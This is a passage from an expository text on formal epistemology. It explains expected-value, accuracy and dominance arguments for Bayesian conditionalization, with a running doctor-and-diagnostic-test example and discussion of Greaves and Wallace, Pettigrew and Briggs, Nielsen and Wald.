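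Under this plan, the doctor treats only in the two "positive" cells of the table, so the plan's expected value under the prior is 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 5 = 0.2. A doctor who plans to move only to 0.5 after a positive result will never treat, so that plan's expected value is 0.

No plan can have an expected value above 0.2, because a plan's expected value is the sum of what it contributes under each test result, and choosing by the conditional credences maximizes each contribution. Treating after a positive result contributes 0.3 × 4 − 0.2 × 5, which equals 0.5 × (0.6 × 4 − 0.4 × 5). The part in brackets is the expected value of treating according to the doctor's conditional credences, and 0.5 is the prior credence in a positive result. The same 0.5 multiplies the value of every option, so the option with the highest expected value by the conditional credences also contributes the most to the plan's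 value by the prior. The same reasoning applies to negative results.

In general, for any option a and any piece of evidence E with credence above zero, summing over the possible states of the world w in which E is true,

Σ P(w) × value of a in w = P(E) × Σ P(w | E) × value of a in w

In Brown's proof, as presented in Pettigrew's (2012) *Bayesian epistemology III*, the available options can depend on the evidence. For example, the argument would still work if a hospital offered surgery only to patients who test positive.

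According to Pettigrew's full result, conditionalizing does at least as well as any rival plan in every decision, and for each rival there is some decision in which conditionalizing does strictly better. In the original treatment decision, a doctor who moves to 0.8 after a positive result does as well as a conditionalizer, who moves to 0.6, because both treat and both expect 0.2. The conditionalizer does better when the treatment is riskier, worth 1 if the patient is ill and −3 if not. The doctor who moves to 0.8 would give it after a positive result, with an expected value of 0.3 × 1 − 0.2 × 3 = −0.3 by the prior, whereas the conditionalizer would withhold it and expect 0. The argument is therefore strongest for people who don't know which decisions their credences will have to guide. A doctor who was certain to face only the original treatment decision would have no practical reason to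 prefer 0.6 to 0.8.

### The value of free information

Brown's theorem compares different ways of responding to evidence. In 1967, the statistician I. J. Good published a closely related theorem about whether to get evidence at all. He showed that someone who will conditionalize can never expect to do worse by looking at free information before making a decision, and expects to do better if there is any chance that the information will change their decision.

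Without the test, the doctor has credence 0.4 that the patient is ill. Treating has an expected value of 0.4 × 4 − 0.6 × 5 = −1.4, so the doctor withholds treatment, which has an expected value of 0. The test raises the expected value to 0.2, so it would be worth having even if running it reduced the value of every outcome by up to 0.2. Deciding without the test amounts to choosing the same option whatever the result. A doctor who sees the result can still do that, but can also choose a different option for each result.

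Good's theorem assumes that the information is free and that looking at it doesn't change the facts that determine the outcome. It also assumes that people maximize expected value, which some theories of rational risk aversion deny, and that they will conditionalize. In the example of the riskier treatment, the doctor who moves to 0.8 after a positive result violates the last assumption. This doctor would expect 0 without the test but −0.3 with it, and so has a reason to turn down a free and perfectly relevant test. This is a problem for anyone who plans to respond to evidence in a way their own prior doesn't support.

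### From decisions to accuracy

Greaves and Wallace thought earlier defenses of conditionalization had missed the obvious question of whether the rule can reasonably be expected to lead to good beliefs. To answer it, they scored the posteriors themselves instead of the decisions people make with them. They proved that the plan to conditionalize has lower expected inaccuracy, by the prior, than any other updating plan, provided that the inaccuracy score is strictly proper and the evidence will come from a partition whose members all have positive prior credence.

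The proof begins with a single piece of evidence E. Write C for your prior credences conditional on E, and Q for any other set of credences you might adopt on learning E. Since C is itself a probability function, strict propriety guarantees that

Σ P(w | E) × inaccuracy of C in w < Σ P(w | E) × inaccuracy of Q in w

The conditional credence P(w | E) is zero in states where E is false and P(w) / P(E) in states where it is true. Multiplying both sides by P(E) therefore leaves a sum over only the states where E is true:

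Σ P(w) × inaccuracy of C in w < Σ P(w) × inaccuracy of Q in w

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Proof of Theorem 12* shows that C is the best response to E by the prior, and stops there. Summing these inequalities across the partition gives the result for whole plans. A rival plan must differ from conditionalization for at least one piece of evidence, so its total expected inaccuracy is strictly higher. Pettigrew calls this proof and Brown's "almost identical". The inaccuracy of the posterior replaces the value of the chosen option, and strict propriety plays the role that choosing the best option played in Brown's proof.

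In the patient example, a credence of x in illness has an expected Brier inaccuracy of 0.24 + (x − 0.6)² after a positive result and 0.16 + (x − 0.2)² after a negative one. Conditionalizing minimizes both by setting x to 0.6 and 0.2 respectively. The two results are equally likely, so the expected inaccuracy of conditionalizing is 0.20. Any other plan increases this by half the squared distance between its credence and the conditional credence, summed over the two results.

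| Plan | Credence after positive | Credence after negative | Expected value, original treatment | Expected inaccuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditionalize | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| Underreact | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.205 |
| Overreact | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.22 |
| Never update | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0.24 |

The underreacting doctor has more accurate credences than the overreacting one but makes a worse decision. This can happen because the treatment decision depends only on which side of 5/9 the credence falls, while the Brier score changes with any change in the credence.

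A theorem in *Proper Calibeating* (2026), based on an idea of the statistician Leonard Savage, shows exactly how the two kinds of value are connected. For any decision, we can score each credence by the loss from the option that a person with that credence would choose. This score is always proper, meaning that nobody can expect to do better by choosing on the basis of credences other than their own. It may not be strictly proper, since credences of 0.6 and 0.8 lead to the same treatment and so get the same score. Conversely, every proper score corresponds to some decision, because we can imagine a person who must announce a credence and then receives a penalty equal to its score. Greaves and Wallace's theorem therefore gives the same result as Brown's theorem does for a person deciding which credence to announce, except that the penalty represents distance from the truth instead of a practical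 loss.

Both theorems rely on the standard learning set-up. Schoenfield (2017) argues that the accuracy theorem fails for people who can't always tell what they have learned. A later section discusses this argument.

### Plans that allow more than one posterior

Pettigrew asks whether the theorems still hold if a plan can allow more than one posterior for the same piece of evidence. Suppose the doctor plans to adopt either 0.5 or 0.7 after a positive result, deciding by coin toss. Each credence is 0.1 away from 0.6, so the expected inaccuracy rises from 0.20 to 0.205. Pettigrew proves that conditionalizing beats every plan of this kind if you score a plan by averaging over the posteriors it allows.

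But instead of using a coin, the doctor might tend to end up at 0.7 with patients who seem sicker and at 0.5 with the others. Suppose the doctor is equally likely to end up at either number after a positive result, and that the probability of illness is 0.7 in the first group and 0.5 in the second. The plan's expected inaccuracy is then 0.195, which is lower than if the doctor moved to 0.6 every time.

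A doctor who had noticed this pattern could treat their own impression as further evidence and conditionalize on it, which would lead to the same credences. However, Pettigrew's point also applies to a doctor whose prior doesn't cover which posterior they will adopt. Such a prior could be extended so that the choice of posterior carries information about the patient, and the plan is permissible if scored that way. Pettigrew thinks defenders of conditionalization need a reason to rule out this way of scoring, and says he can't see what it would be.

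### Should an inaccuracy score be strictly proper?

Greaves and Wallace also have a more general result that doesn't require strict propriety. Lewis and Fallis (2016) explain in *Accuracy, conditionalization, and probabilism* that, on this result, the best plan is "quasi-conditionalization", in which you work out your conditional credences and then use them to find and adopt the credences with the lowest expected inaccuracy. Under a strictly proper score, these are the conditional credences themselves. Plain distance from the truth isn't a strictly proper score. If it measures inaccuracy, the best plan is to become certain of illness after a positive result and certain of health after a negative one. This plan has an expected inaccuracy of 0.3, compared with 0.4 for conditionalizing. So the case for conditionalization in particular depends on strict propriety.

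Lewis and Fallis accept strict propriety but argue that a good score should also improve when someone rules out a falsehood, and that the Brier score doesn't always do so. Suppose a detective has credence 1/7 that Tom is the murderer, 3/7 that Dick is and 3/7 that Harry is. Tom did it. The detective then finds evidence that clears Harry and has no bearing on whether it was Tom or Dick. Conditionalizing gives credences of 1/4 in Tom and 3/4 in Dick. This looks like progress, but the detective's Brier score worsens from 1.10 to 1.13, because the increased confidence in Dick outweighs the gains from ruling out Harry and becoming more confident in Tom.

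Some scores avoid this result. The logarithmic score, for example, is minus the natural logarithm of the credence in the true hypothesis. The detective's score improves from 1.95 to 1.39, and the score is strictly proper, so it supports conditionalization. But it ignores credences in false hypotheses, so someone certain of every hypothesis at once would get a perfect score. It therefore can't support the accuracy argument for the probability axioms, which requires every incoherent set of credences to be less accurate than some coherent alternative. A version of the logarithmic score that also counts credences in false hypotheses has the same problem as the Brier score. With starting credences of 1/13, 6/13 and 6/13, clearing Harry worsens the detective's score from 3.80 to 3.89.

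Lewis and Fallis prove that this happens with any continuous, strictly proper score that adds up the inaccuracy of each credence and treats truth and falsehood symmetrically. Under such a score, a credence of 1/2 has the same inaccuracy, m, whether the proposition is true or false. A credence of 1 has either the best possible score, b, or the worst, t. Someone with credence 1/2 must expect a jump to certainty to increase inaccuracy, so 2m is less than b + t. Suppose the detective has credence 0 in Tom and 1/2 in each of the others. The two false hypotheses contribute 2m to the detective's inaccuracy. After clearing Harry, the detective has credence 1 in Dick and 0 in Harry, which together contribute t + b, a larger amount. Since the score is continuous, the same holds if the credence in Tom starts slightly above zero.

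They conclude that some known scores support conditionalization and others support the probability axioms, but none supports both.

In *Decreasing accuracy through learning*, Schwarz was initially inclined to agree that the popular scores are flawed. He had assumed that conditionalizing on a truth could never make credences less accurate, but found that this was false when he tried to prove it. One possible reply is that the problem might disappear if all the possibilities started out equally likely. Lewis and Fallis object that later evidence could still skew someone's credences towards a false hypothesis. Schwarz answers that this can't happen to someone who only ever conditionalizes, because the possibilities they haven't ruled out stay equally likely. He instead rejects the reply because someone who starts with equal credence in every possibility can't learn from experience. A reasonable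 prior has to favor worlds in which, for instance, random samples tend to be representative.

A reader of Schwarz's post defended the scores with an example of misleading evidence. Suppose a drug is safe, but by a very unlikely coincidence everyone in a large random sample of patients died within a week of taking it. Learning this fact would make a reasonable person confident that the drug is deadly, and they would be worse off for it. But before seeing the sample, they were right to expect it to improve their beliefs. Schwarz replied that he was becoming more sympathetic to the idea that conditionalizing can reduce accuracy in unfavorable conditions.

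This seems to be the better view of the murder case too. The theorem promises an improvement only in expectation, so an unlucky case doesn't refute it. Before looking into Harry, the detective has an expected inaccuracy of 0.61, and planning to conditionalize on whether Harry did it reduces this to 0.21. If Dick did it, clearing Harry reduces the detective's Brier score from 0.53 to 0.13, and the detective thinks Dick is three times as likely as Tom to be guilty. If Tom did it, someone who accepts the Brier score has to say that clearing Harry moves the detective slightly further from the truth. This is not so strange, because the detective is now 75% confident that Dick, who is also innocent, is guilty.

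### Judging a plan by the prior

Both theorems use the prior to calculate expected value. This isn't circular, because the calculation doesn't assume that the conditional credences are the right ones to adopt. The doctor needs only the credences in the four cells and a value or score for each outcome. Conditional credences come into the proof when the doctor groups the cells by test result.

The calculation assumes that the prior is worth relying on. The second doctor from the earlier example thinks that only one patient in a hundred has the disease. By that prior, the first doctor's plan to treat after a positive result has an expected value of about −1.6, and never treating is better. Each doctor correctly judges that their own conditional credences are the best ones to plan on. Even when someone has good reason to think their own prior is a mistake, the theorems support only updating from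 that prior.

This dependence on the prior is one reason Pettigrew and Briggs looked for an argument based on dominance. Like Lewis's betting argument, the theorems are about plans, so they don't establish what to believe once the result is in.

### When beliefs affect the facts

Both proofs weight each state of the world by the prior credence in it, whichever plan the doctor is considering. This makes sense if the plan doesn't affect which state is actual. A doctor's opinion can't change whether a patient is already ill, but it might well affect whether the patient recovers.

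Hilary Greaves described a case in 2013 in which this influence matters. Konek and Levinstein quote it in full in *The Foundations of Epistemic Decision Theory* (2017). Emily can see a child playing in front of her. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If her credence that there is a child in front of her is x, each of them will come out to play with probability 1 − 0.5x. If her credence is 1, she will be right about the first child but can do no better than a credence of 0.5 about each of the other ten, for a total Brier score of 2.5. If her credence is 0, she will be wrong about the first child, but all ten others will certainly come out and she can be right about them, for a better score of 1. It seems that Emily should deny what she can plainly see if her goal is accuracy.

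Carr uses a simpler case in *Epistemic Utility Theory and the Aim of Belief*. A perfectly reliable yoga teacher tells you that your chance of managing a handstand will equal your credence that you will manage it. Suppose your prior credence in success, conditional on this information, is 0.5. Conditionalizing then gives you a credence of 0.5, which has a Brier score of 0.25 whether or not you succeed. You could instead become certain that you will succeed or that you will fail, and either belief would make itself true and score a perfect 0.

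This doesn't contradict Greaves and Wallace's theorem, because the theorem measures expected accuracy in an unusual way. Carr compares it with the measures that decision theorists use for ordinary actions. For a set of credences C, the theorem uses

Σ P(w) × accuracy of C in w

while evidential decision theory, which treats an action as evidence about the world, would use

Σ P(w | you adopt C) × accuracy of C in w

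Causal decision theory instead evaluates C by what adopting it would cause. In the handstand case, like evidential decision theory, it implies that you should be certain one way or the other. The theorem's formula ignores the fact that you would have the credences it evaluates. It gives certainty of success an expected Brier score of 0.5, although you know that if you were certain of success, your score would be 0.

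According to Carr, the accuracy argument therefore faces a dilemma. If expected accuracy takes account of the effects of believing something, it fits the idea that belief aims at truth but conflicts with conditionalization. If it ignores these effects, it supports conditionalization, but the aim of having accurate beliefs no longer explains why anyone should maximize it. Greaves thought that certainty is the rational response to cases like the handstand, since only certainty guarantees a perfect match with the truth. Carr disagrees and thinks a credence of 0.5 is perfectly reasonable. Carr's reasons are that the teacher's information is symmetrical between success and failure, that you might have good evidence that you tend to stay unsure in such situations, and that it would be odd for the same evidence to support certainty of success and certainty of failure but nothing in between. Carr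 concludes that following the evidence and pursuing accuracy are different goals, and that the formula in the theorem needs a new justification.

Michael Caie has used cases of this kind against the probability axioms themselves. In Carr's version, you will manage the handstand if and only if your credence that you will is at most 0.5. The most accurate credences are 0.5 that you will succeed and 0 that you won't, even though these add up to only 0.5. James Joyce has replied that it can make sense to do something that leaves you in a defective state, just as it can make sense to take a pill that you know will make you choose irrationally later. Carr thinks this reply is plausible for Caie's case but not for the original handstand. A credence of 1 in success is coherent, and the only thing wrong with it is how you arrived at it. Joyce would have to recommend that change of mind as an act and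 also condemn it as an irrational way to update.

Konek and Levinstein offer a broader defense based on the difference between acts and beliefs. In an example they borrow from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, a detective follows a man around a shop and writes down what he buys. If the man buys margarine when butter is on his shopping list, the mistake is in what he did, but if the detective then writes down butter, that mistake is in the record. Actions are good when they bring the world into line with what we want, whereas beliefs are good when they fit the world as it is. If Emily cares only about accuracy, denying the first child's existence is a successful act. But by her own judgment she would then be in a worse state than someone who believed all eleven children were there, so her beliefs would be irrational.

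This gives the theorem's formula a natural interpretation, since you can ask how well a set of credences fits the world whether or not anyone has them. It also means giving up the idea that a rational person will do whatever makes their beliefs more accurate. That seems right as an account of what evidence supports, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know which updating plan will actually leave them with the most accurate beliefs. In cases like these, as in Horowitz's pet-shop example, that plan may not be conditionalization.

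### When a policy affects outcomes elsewhere

A similar problem can arise for decisions, even if your credences have no effect on the facts. In counterfactual mugging, a thought experiment Vladimir Nesov proposed in 2009, a being that is extremely good at predicting people tosses a fair coin. If the coin lands tails, the being asks you for $100. If it lands heads, the being gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after tails. You learn that the coin has landed tails and must decide whether to pay.

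Before the toss, a policy of paying has an expected value of 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950, while a policy of refusing has an expected value of $0. After you learn that the coin landed tails, paying just costs you $100. A person who conditionalizes and then chooses the act with the highest expected value will refuse, and so will miss the $10,000 whenever the coin lands heads. Someone who ignored the result and chose by their prior would pay.

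Brown's theorem doesn't apply here, because its proof evaluates your choice after each piece of evidence separately. What you receive after heads depends on what you would do after tails, so the best policy may not be to make the best choice in each situation. Good's theorem fails for the same reason. You would expect to gain $4,950 if you committed to paying before you saw the coin, but nothing if you looked first and would then refuse, so it would be reasonable to turn down the free look.

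Philosophers and decision theorists disagree about whether you should pay if you haven't committed yourself. Those who favor paying can still accept conditionalization as a rule for credences, because you ought to be certain that the coin landed tails whether or not you should pay, and Greaves and Wallace's theorem applies as usual to that belief. They reject the further step of choosing whatever has the best expected outcome according to your updated credences.

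## The dominance argument: strategies that are less accurate in every case

The expected-value arguments evaluate each plan using a prior, which may be a bad one. A dominance argument avoids this by showing that some alternative to a plan is more accurate in every possible case. As Pettigrew and Briggs point out, it also needs a weaker principle of choice. Some theories of rational risk aversion reject maximizing expected value, but all decision theorists agree that you should not choose an option if another is sure to turn out better, as long as your choice doesn't affect which case is actual.

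### Credences at one time

The argument extends an older one for the probability axioms. The doctor in an earlier example, who could lose 0.1 to a bookie, had credence 0.4 that a patient is ill and 0.7 that the patient is not. These credences have a total Brier score of 0.85 if the patient is ill and 0.25 if not. Credences of 0.35 and 0.65 would score 0.845 and 0.245, which is slightly more accurate either way, and the doctor can work this out without knowing anything about the patient.

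De Finetti proved that if the Brier score measures inaccuracy, then for any credences that break the axioms, some credences that obey them are more accurate in every case. *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules* (Predd, Osherson and colleagues, 2007; journal version 2009) extends this result to every continuous, strictly proper score that adds up the inaccuracy of separate credences. Under any of these scores, if your credences obey the axioms, no other credences are at least as accurate in every case.

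The proof is geometric. The doctor's two credences form the point (0.4, 0.7). The perfect credences are (1, 0) if the patient is ill and (0, 1) if not. Pairs that obey the axioms lie on the straight line between these two points, because each is a weighted average of them. The doctor's point lies off the line, and the nearest point on it is (0.35, 0.65). Moving there brings the doctor closer to both ends. The Brier score is the squared distance from the end that represents the truth, so it falls whether or not the patient is ill. With more propositions the line becomes a solid shape, and other scores use measures of separation other than squared distance, but the reasoning is the same.

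Strict propriety explains why credences that obey the axioms are not dominated. An alternative that scored at least as well in every case would also have at least as good an expected score, calculated with the original credences, and strict propriety rules that out.

Being dominated is a serious fault only if the better alternative isn't dominated too. Kelley (2023), in *A Contextual Accuracy Dominance Argument for Probabilism*, follows Pettigrew on this point. If every option is worse than another, as when you win whatever sum you name, none of them can be an irrational choice.

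### Scoring a prior and a plan together

Pettigrew and Briggs apply the same idea to strategies. In each possible case, they add the inaccuracy of the prior to the inaccuracy of the posterior that the plan assigns to the evidence you would receive. They assume the standard learning set-up and the same kind of score as Predd and colleagues. Their theorem makes three claims:

- If a strategy contains credences that break the axioms, some conditionalizing strategy that obeys them does at least as well in every case and better in at least one.
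- If a strategy doesn't conditionalize, some conditionalizing strategy that obeys the axioms is more accurate in every case.
- If a strategy conditionalizes and obeys the axioms, no alternative does at least as well in every case and better in at least one.

The doctor in this example has the prior from the original table but plans to move only to a credence of 0.5 in illness after a positive result. To keep the arithmetic short, we can score three credences. These are the prior credences of 0.5 in a positive result and 0.3 in "ill and positive", and the posterior of 0.5 in illness. The posterior counts only if the result is positive, because otherwise the doctor never adopts it. The alternative strategy has prior credences of 0.515 and 0.27192 and a posterior of 0.528. It conditionalizes, since 0.27192 / 0.515 = 0.528.

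| Brier score | Ill, positive | Not ill, positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's prior | 0.740 | 0.340 | 0.340 |
| Doctor's posterior | 0.250 | 0.250 | not adopted |
| Doctor's total | 0.990 | 0.590 | 0.340 |
| Alternative prior | 0.765 | 0.309 | 0.339 |
| Alternative posterior | 0.223 | 0.279 | not adopted |
| Alternative total | 0.988 | 0.588 | 0.339 |

The alternative does better in every case, though by small margins. Neither the doctor's prior nor the posterior can be beaten in this way on its own. The prior obeys the axioms, so no other prior does better in every case, and no other posterior does better than 0.5 both when the patient is ill and when the patient is healthy. Correcting the posterior to 0.6 would not guarantee an improvement, because it would raise the total from 0.59 to 0.70 if a healthy patient tested positive. The theorem therefore shows that the combination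 is flawed, but not which part should change.

### How the proof works

Pettigrew and Briggs treat a strategy as a single point, with a coordinate for each of its credences. In the example, the target is (1, 1, 1) if the patient is ill and tests positive, and (1, 0, 0) if the patient is healthy and tests positive. If the test is negative, the two prior credences should have been 0, but there is nothing to check the posterior against. The target therefore uses the doctor's own posterior as its third coordinate, giving (0, 0, 0.5).

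If the prior obeys the axioms, a strategy conditionalizes exactly when its point is the average of its targets, weighted by the prior. Here the weights are 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, and the average is (0.5, 0.3, 0.55), which differs from the doctor's point of (0.5, 0.3, 0.5). If the posterior were 0.6, the last coordinate of the point would be 0.6, and so would that of the average, since 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.6.

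The doctor's point therefore lies outside the triangle that the three targets form. The nearest point inside it, roughly (0.511, 0.278, 0.522), is closer to all three targets, so it represents a strategy that is more accurate in every case. But this strategy doesn't conditionalize either, because 0.278 / 0.511 is about 0.54, not 0.522.

The proof needs one more step to find a strategy that conditionalizes. From all the strategies that do at least as well in every case as the one already found, we can choose the one with the lowest total inaccuracy across the cases. No strategy can dominate it, since one that did would have a lower total. It must therefore conditionalize, because the triangle argument shows that any strategy that doesn't is dominated. Pettigrew and Briggs reach the same conclusion with a longer proof that uses a transfinite sequence of ever better strategies.

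### Why the result is about consistency

Pettigrew and Briggs see their theorem as the counterpart of Lewis's betting argument, with lost accuracy in place of lost money. In de Finetti's penalty test, a forecast conditional on E incurs a penalty only if E occurs, just as the doctor's posterior does. *Subjective probability, trivalent logics and compound conditionals* (2023) explains that this test and the betting test classify the same sets of conditional forecasts as coherent.

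Pettigrew and Briggs conclude that failing to plan to conditionalize is inconsistent as well as unreasonable. They acknowledge that the expected-accuracy argument might already show this, since any plan other than conditionalizing has lower expected accuracy relative to every probabilistic prior. The dominance theorem still adds something, because it doesn't rely on expectations calculated from your prior.

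Consistency may not always matter most. Susan Vineberg describes people who can't shake off an unreasonable attitude. They may have to either stay inconsistent or bring their other attitudes into line with it, which makes those unreasonable too.

### Nielsen's correction

Nielsen (2021), in *Accuracy-Dominance and Conditionalization*, showed that one of the three claims is false, because some conditionalizing strategies are dominated in the weaker sense. The problem concerns evidence with a prior probability of zero.

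Suppose a disease has three strains. A doctor has credence 0 that a patient has the first strain and credence 1/2 in each of the other two, and will learn only whether it is the first. If it is, the doctor plans to become certain that it is the second. This plan is absurd, but it counts as conditionalizing. Pettigrew and Briggs's definition requires only that the prior credence in E, multiplied by the planned posterior in any proposition A, equals the prior credence in "A and E". If the prior credence in E is zero, both sides are zero whatever the plan is.

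A more sensible plan would be to become certain of the first strain on learning that the patient has it. The two plans do equally well if the patient has the second or third strain. If the patient has the first strain, the sensible plan has a Brier penalty of 0 and the absurd one has a penalty of 4, summed over every proposition about which strain it is. The original proof did not account for this possibility. It relied on Greaves and Wallace's theorem that conditionalizing has the best expected accuracy, but two plans can tie in expectation and still differ in cases with prior probability zero.

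Nielsen solves this by requiring that a plan always assign credence 1 to the evidence received, a condition he names after the mathematician David Blackwell. If a conditionalizing strategy obeys the axioms and meets this condition, no alternative does at least as well in every case and better in some. If it fails the condition, some alternative that meets the condition does. Every strategy that doesn't conditionalize is therefore dominated by one that is itself undominated, as the argument requires. Nielsen also offers a shorter proof, which assumes that the nearest point in the geometric argument already conditionalizes. The patient example shows that it need not, but choosing the strategy with the lowest total fills this gap.

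### Adding up inaccuracy across times

The result depends heavily on adding the two scores together, because the doctor does worse in every case only if accuracy at one time can make up for inaccuracy at another. If the patient is ill and tests positive, the alternative in the table has a less accurate prior than the doctor but makes up for it with a more accurate posterior. If a healthy patient tests positive, the alternative's posterior is less accurate than the doctor's, and its more accurate prior makes up for that.

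Pettigrew and Briggs's argument still works if the prior and the posterior have different weights, perhaps because someone cares less about being accurate later. But it fails under some other ways of combining their scores. Suppose a strategy is only as accurate as the less accurate of its prior and posterior. In the example, that is always the doctor's prior. An alternative strategy could then be at least as accurate as the doctor's in every case only if its prior were too. By Predd and colleagues' theorem, no other prior is, so nothing would dominate the doctor's strategy. This would be a strange way to score strategies, since it gives no credit for improving the more accurate part, but it shows that the argument needs more than a strictly proper score at each time.

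Pettigrew and Briggs defend adding up accuracy across times by arguing that it is better to be more accurate over a lifetime, in total or on average. A skeptic could insist that only accuracy at a given time matters, or that a loss spread over several times is a misfortune that is nobody's fault. Pettigrew and Briggs admit they aren't sure how to settle this disagreement.

Rooyakkers (2024), in *All About Actual Accuracy-Dominance*, notes that you have both your prior and your plan before the evidence arrives, so the sum combines two kinds of attitude held at the same time rather than attitudes held at different times. This helps against skeptics who deny that rationality requires any consistency over time, but it doesn't explain why accuracy in one attitude should compensate for inaccuracy in the other. The assumption that the two should be added therefore remains the argument's most questionable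 premise.

### Relaxing the other assumptions

Adding up the inaccuracy of separate credences held at the same time is a further assumption. Pettigrew once defended it by arguing that a person's credences are a collection of separate states. In *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* (2022), he considers that a flimsy basis, since accuracy might also depend on how credences relate to each other. For example, if two propositions are both true, it might be more accurate to have equal credence in them. The Brier score already rewards this, but other such features might be impossible to capture by addition.

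Pettigrew therefore tried to prove the dominance results from continuity and strict propriety alone. Nielsen (2022), in *On the Best Accuracy Arguments for Probabilism*, found mistakes in the proof for credences at one time and gave a correct one. Pruss (2021), in *Proper Scoring Rules and Domination*, proved the same result by a different method. Pettigrew's theorem about updating uses the same strategy as the faulty proof, so it needs checking too. It also still relies on adding the inaccuracy of the prior to that of the posterior.

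If that theorem holds, it supports a version of Reflection that applies only to the future credences you endorse, which excludes any that a drug like LSQ would give you. In the standard learning set-up, that version implies that you should plan to conditionalize.

The theorems also assume that you have credences in only finitely many propositions. *On Accuracy and Coherence with Infinite Opinion Sets* (Kelley 2020) shows that with infinitely many, credences can obey the axioms and still be dominated. Suppose someone is unsure about the value of a whole number and, for every N, has credence 1/√(N + 1) that it is at least N. These credences obey the axioms, but their Brier scores add up to infinity whatever the number is, while becoming certain of any particular number, even the wrong one, would give a finite total. James Walsh proved that the link between obeying the axioms and avoiding dominance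 holds again if each successive proposition counts half as much as the one before.

### Credences people actually adopt

Rooyakkers has adapted the argument to the credences a person actually has before and after learning E, whether or not they had a plan. The later credences count only in cases where E is true, and in all other cases every set of credences receives the same fixed score. Rooyakkers justifies this with the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow's idea that learning E gives you a reason to stop caring about accuracy in cases that E rules out. With this scoring, a person is dominated if and only if they don't conditionalize. The patient example fits this version because the posterior counts only after a positive result. A doctor who ends up at 0.5 without having planned to is therefore dominated, just like one who planned it.

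However, this version still scores the earlier credences in every case, including those the doctor can now rule out. If the earlier credences were also scored only in cases with a positive result, even a doctor who conditionalizes would score worse than someone who had been certain of a positive result all along. And once the result is in, the doctor can change only the posterior. Moving it from 0.5 to 0.6 improves accuracy if the patient is ill and reduces it if not, so dominance alone gives no reason to make that move.

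### Wald's complete class theorem

In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proved a similar theorem about decisions. He considered rules that choose an action for each possible set of data, and compared their average results under each hypothesis. These averages depend on how likely each hypothesis makes the data, but not on a prior. Statisticians call a rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one.

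Take the earlier treatment decision, where treating is worth 4 if the patient is ill and −5 if not, and where 75% of ill patients and one third of healthy ones test positive. There are four simple rules:

| Rule | Average value if ill | Average value if not ill | Prior credences in illness for which it is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treat everyone | 4 | −5 | above about 0.77 |
| Treat after a positive result | 3 | −1.67 | about 0.36 to 0.77 |
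| Treat nobody | 0 | 0 | below about 0.36 |
| Treat after a negative result | 1 | −3.33 | none |

Treating only after a negative result is worse than treating only after a positive one, whether or not the patient is ill. It is also the only rule that no prior recommends. Wald proved that, under certain conditions, if a rule isn't best under any prior, another rule that is best under some prior does at least as well under every hypothesis and better under at least one.

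The simplest version of the theorem assumes finitely many hypotheses, rules that can choose at random, losses with a lower bound, and a set of achievable results that includes its boundary. With infinitely many hypotheses, the theorem needs extra conditions or has to include rules that are only limits of Bayesian ones. For example, under squared-error loss, the sample average is an admissible estimate of the mean of a normal distribution with known variance, but it isn't the best estimate under any ordinary prior. Conversely, if there are finitely many hypotheses and a prior gives each of them a positive probability, any rule that is best under that prior is admissible. If the prior gives some hypothesis zero probability, a rule that is best under it can be inadmissible, much as in Nielsen's counterexample.

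Wald's theorem requires less of people than Pettigrew and Briggs's does, because it gives a reason to make decisions that conditionalizing could have produced without requiring anyone to have the corresponding beliefs. For example, a doctor who treats after a positive result acts as if conditionalizing a suitable prior on that result, but may have no credences.

### Undominated but badly wrong

Treating nobody is admissible because it is the best rule if the patient is healthy, but it would be disastrous in a clinic where most patients are ill. The dominance argument does not rule out bad priors either. The doctor who conditionalizes from a prior of one in a hundred is undominated, even if forty in a hundred patients have the disease.

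A dogmatic prior is also undominated. Suppose a third doctor is certain that the patient is healthy and conditionalizes on the test, which leaves that certainty unchanged. Counting only the credence in illness before and after the test, this doctor's total Brier score is 0, which is perfect, if the patient is healthy and 2, the worst possible, if the patient is ill. The original doctor, who conditionalizes from a prior of 0.4, scores between 0.20 and 0.52 if the patient is healthy and between 0.52 and 1 if the patient is ill. No strategy can dominate the dogmatic doctor's, because no other strategy achieves a perfect score whenever the patient is healthy.

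Harsher penalties would not change this. Pruss (2021), in *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules*, suggests that zero credence in a truth is in one sense an infinitely bad error, since conditionalizing on evidence with positive probability can never correct it. A strictly proper score can make the penalty for this error infinite. The dogmatic doctor would then score infinitely badly if the patient were ill, but still perfectly if the patient were healthy, and so would remain undominated.

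## From the best plan to what you should believe later

Suppose the doctor plans to move to 0.6 after a positive result but moves to 0.5 when the result comes back positive. The expected-value and dominance theorems show that the plan was a good one to make, but not that the doctor had to carry it out.

Pettigrew and Briggs illustrate this gap with the example of someone who changes their mind and sells cinema tickets at a loss. They think their theorem supports a wide-scope norm against having both a conditional credence of 0.6 in the morning and a credence of 0.5 in the afternoon. But they deny that the theorem requires a doctor who had the first credence to avoid the second, because the doctor may have changed their mind.

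### Sticking to the plan

One way to close the gap is to adopt a principle that the philosopher Sarah Paul calls diachronic continence. As Pettigrew and Briggs state the principle, making a plan and then not following it is irrational, at least if nothing has happened that you didn't allow for. The doctor allowed for a positive result, so the principle requires the move to 0.6. But the person who sold the tickets seems irrational under this principle, if all they did between morning and afternoon was think again. Anyone who finds the sale reasonable has a reason to doubt the principle.

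Gallow (2019), in *Learning and Value Change*, doubts that you should carry out a plan just because it was rational to adopt, citing Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle. A billionaire will pay you a fortune if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next day that would make you briefly ill. You get the money whether or not you drink it. It may be rational to plan to drink the toxin, but by morning you have nothing to gain from drinking it. The doctor's case differs from the puzzle because the doctor's plan is valuable only if the doctor carries it out. Gallow's other objection is more damaging. Someone who cares only about accuracy has no interest in keeping to plans for their own sake, so an accuracy argument can't simply assume that they should keep to them.

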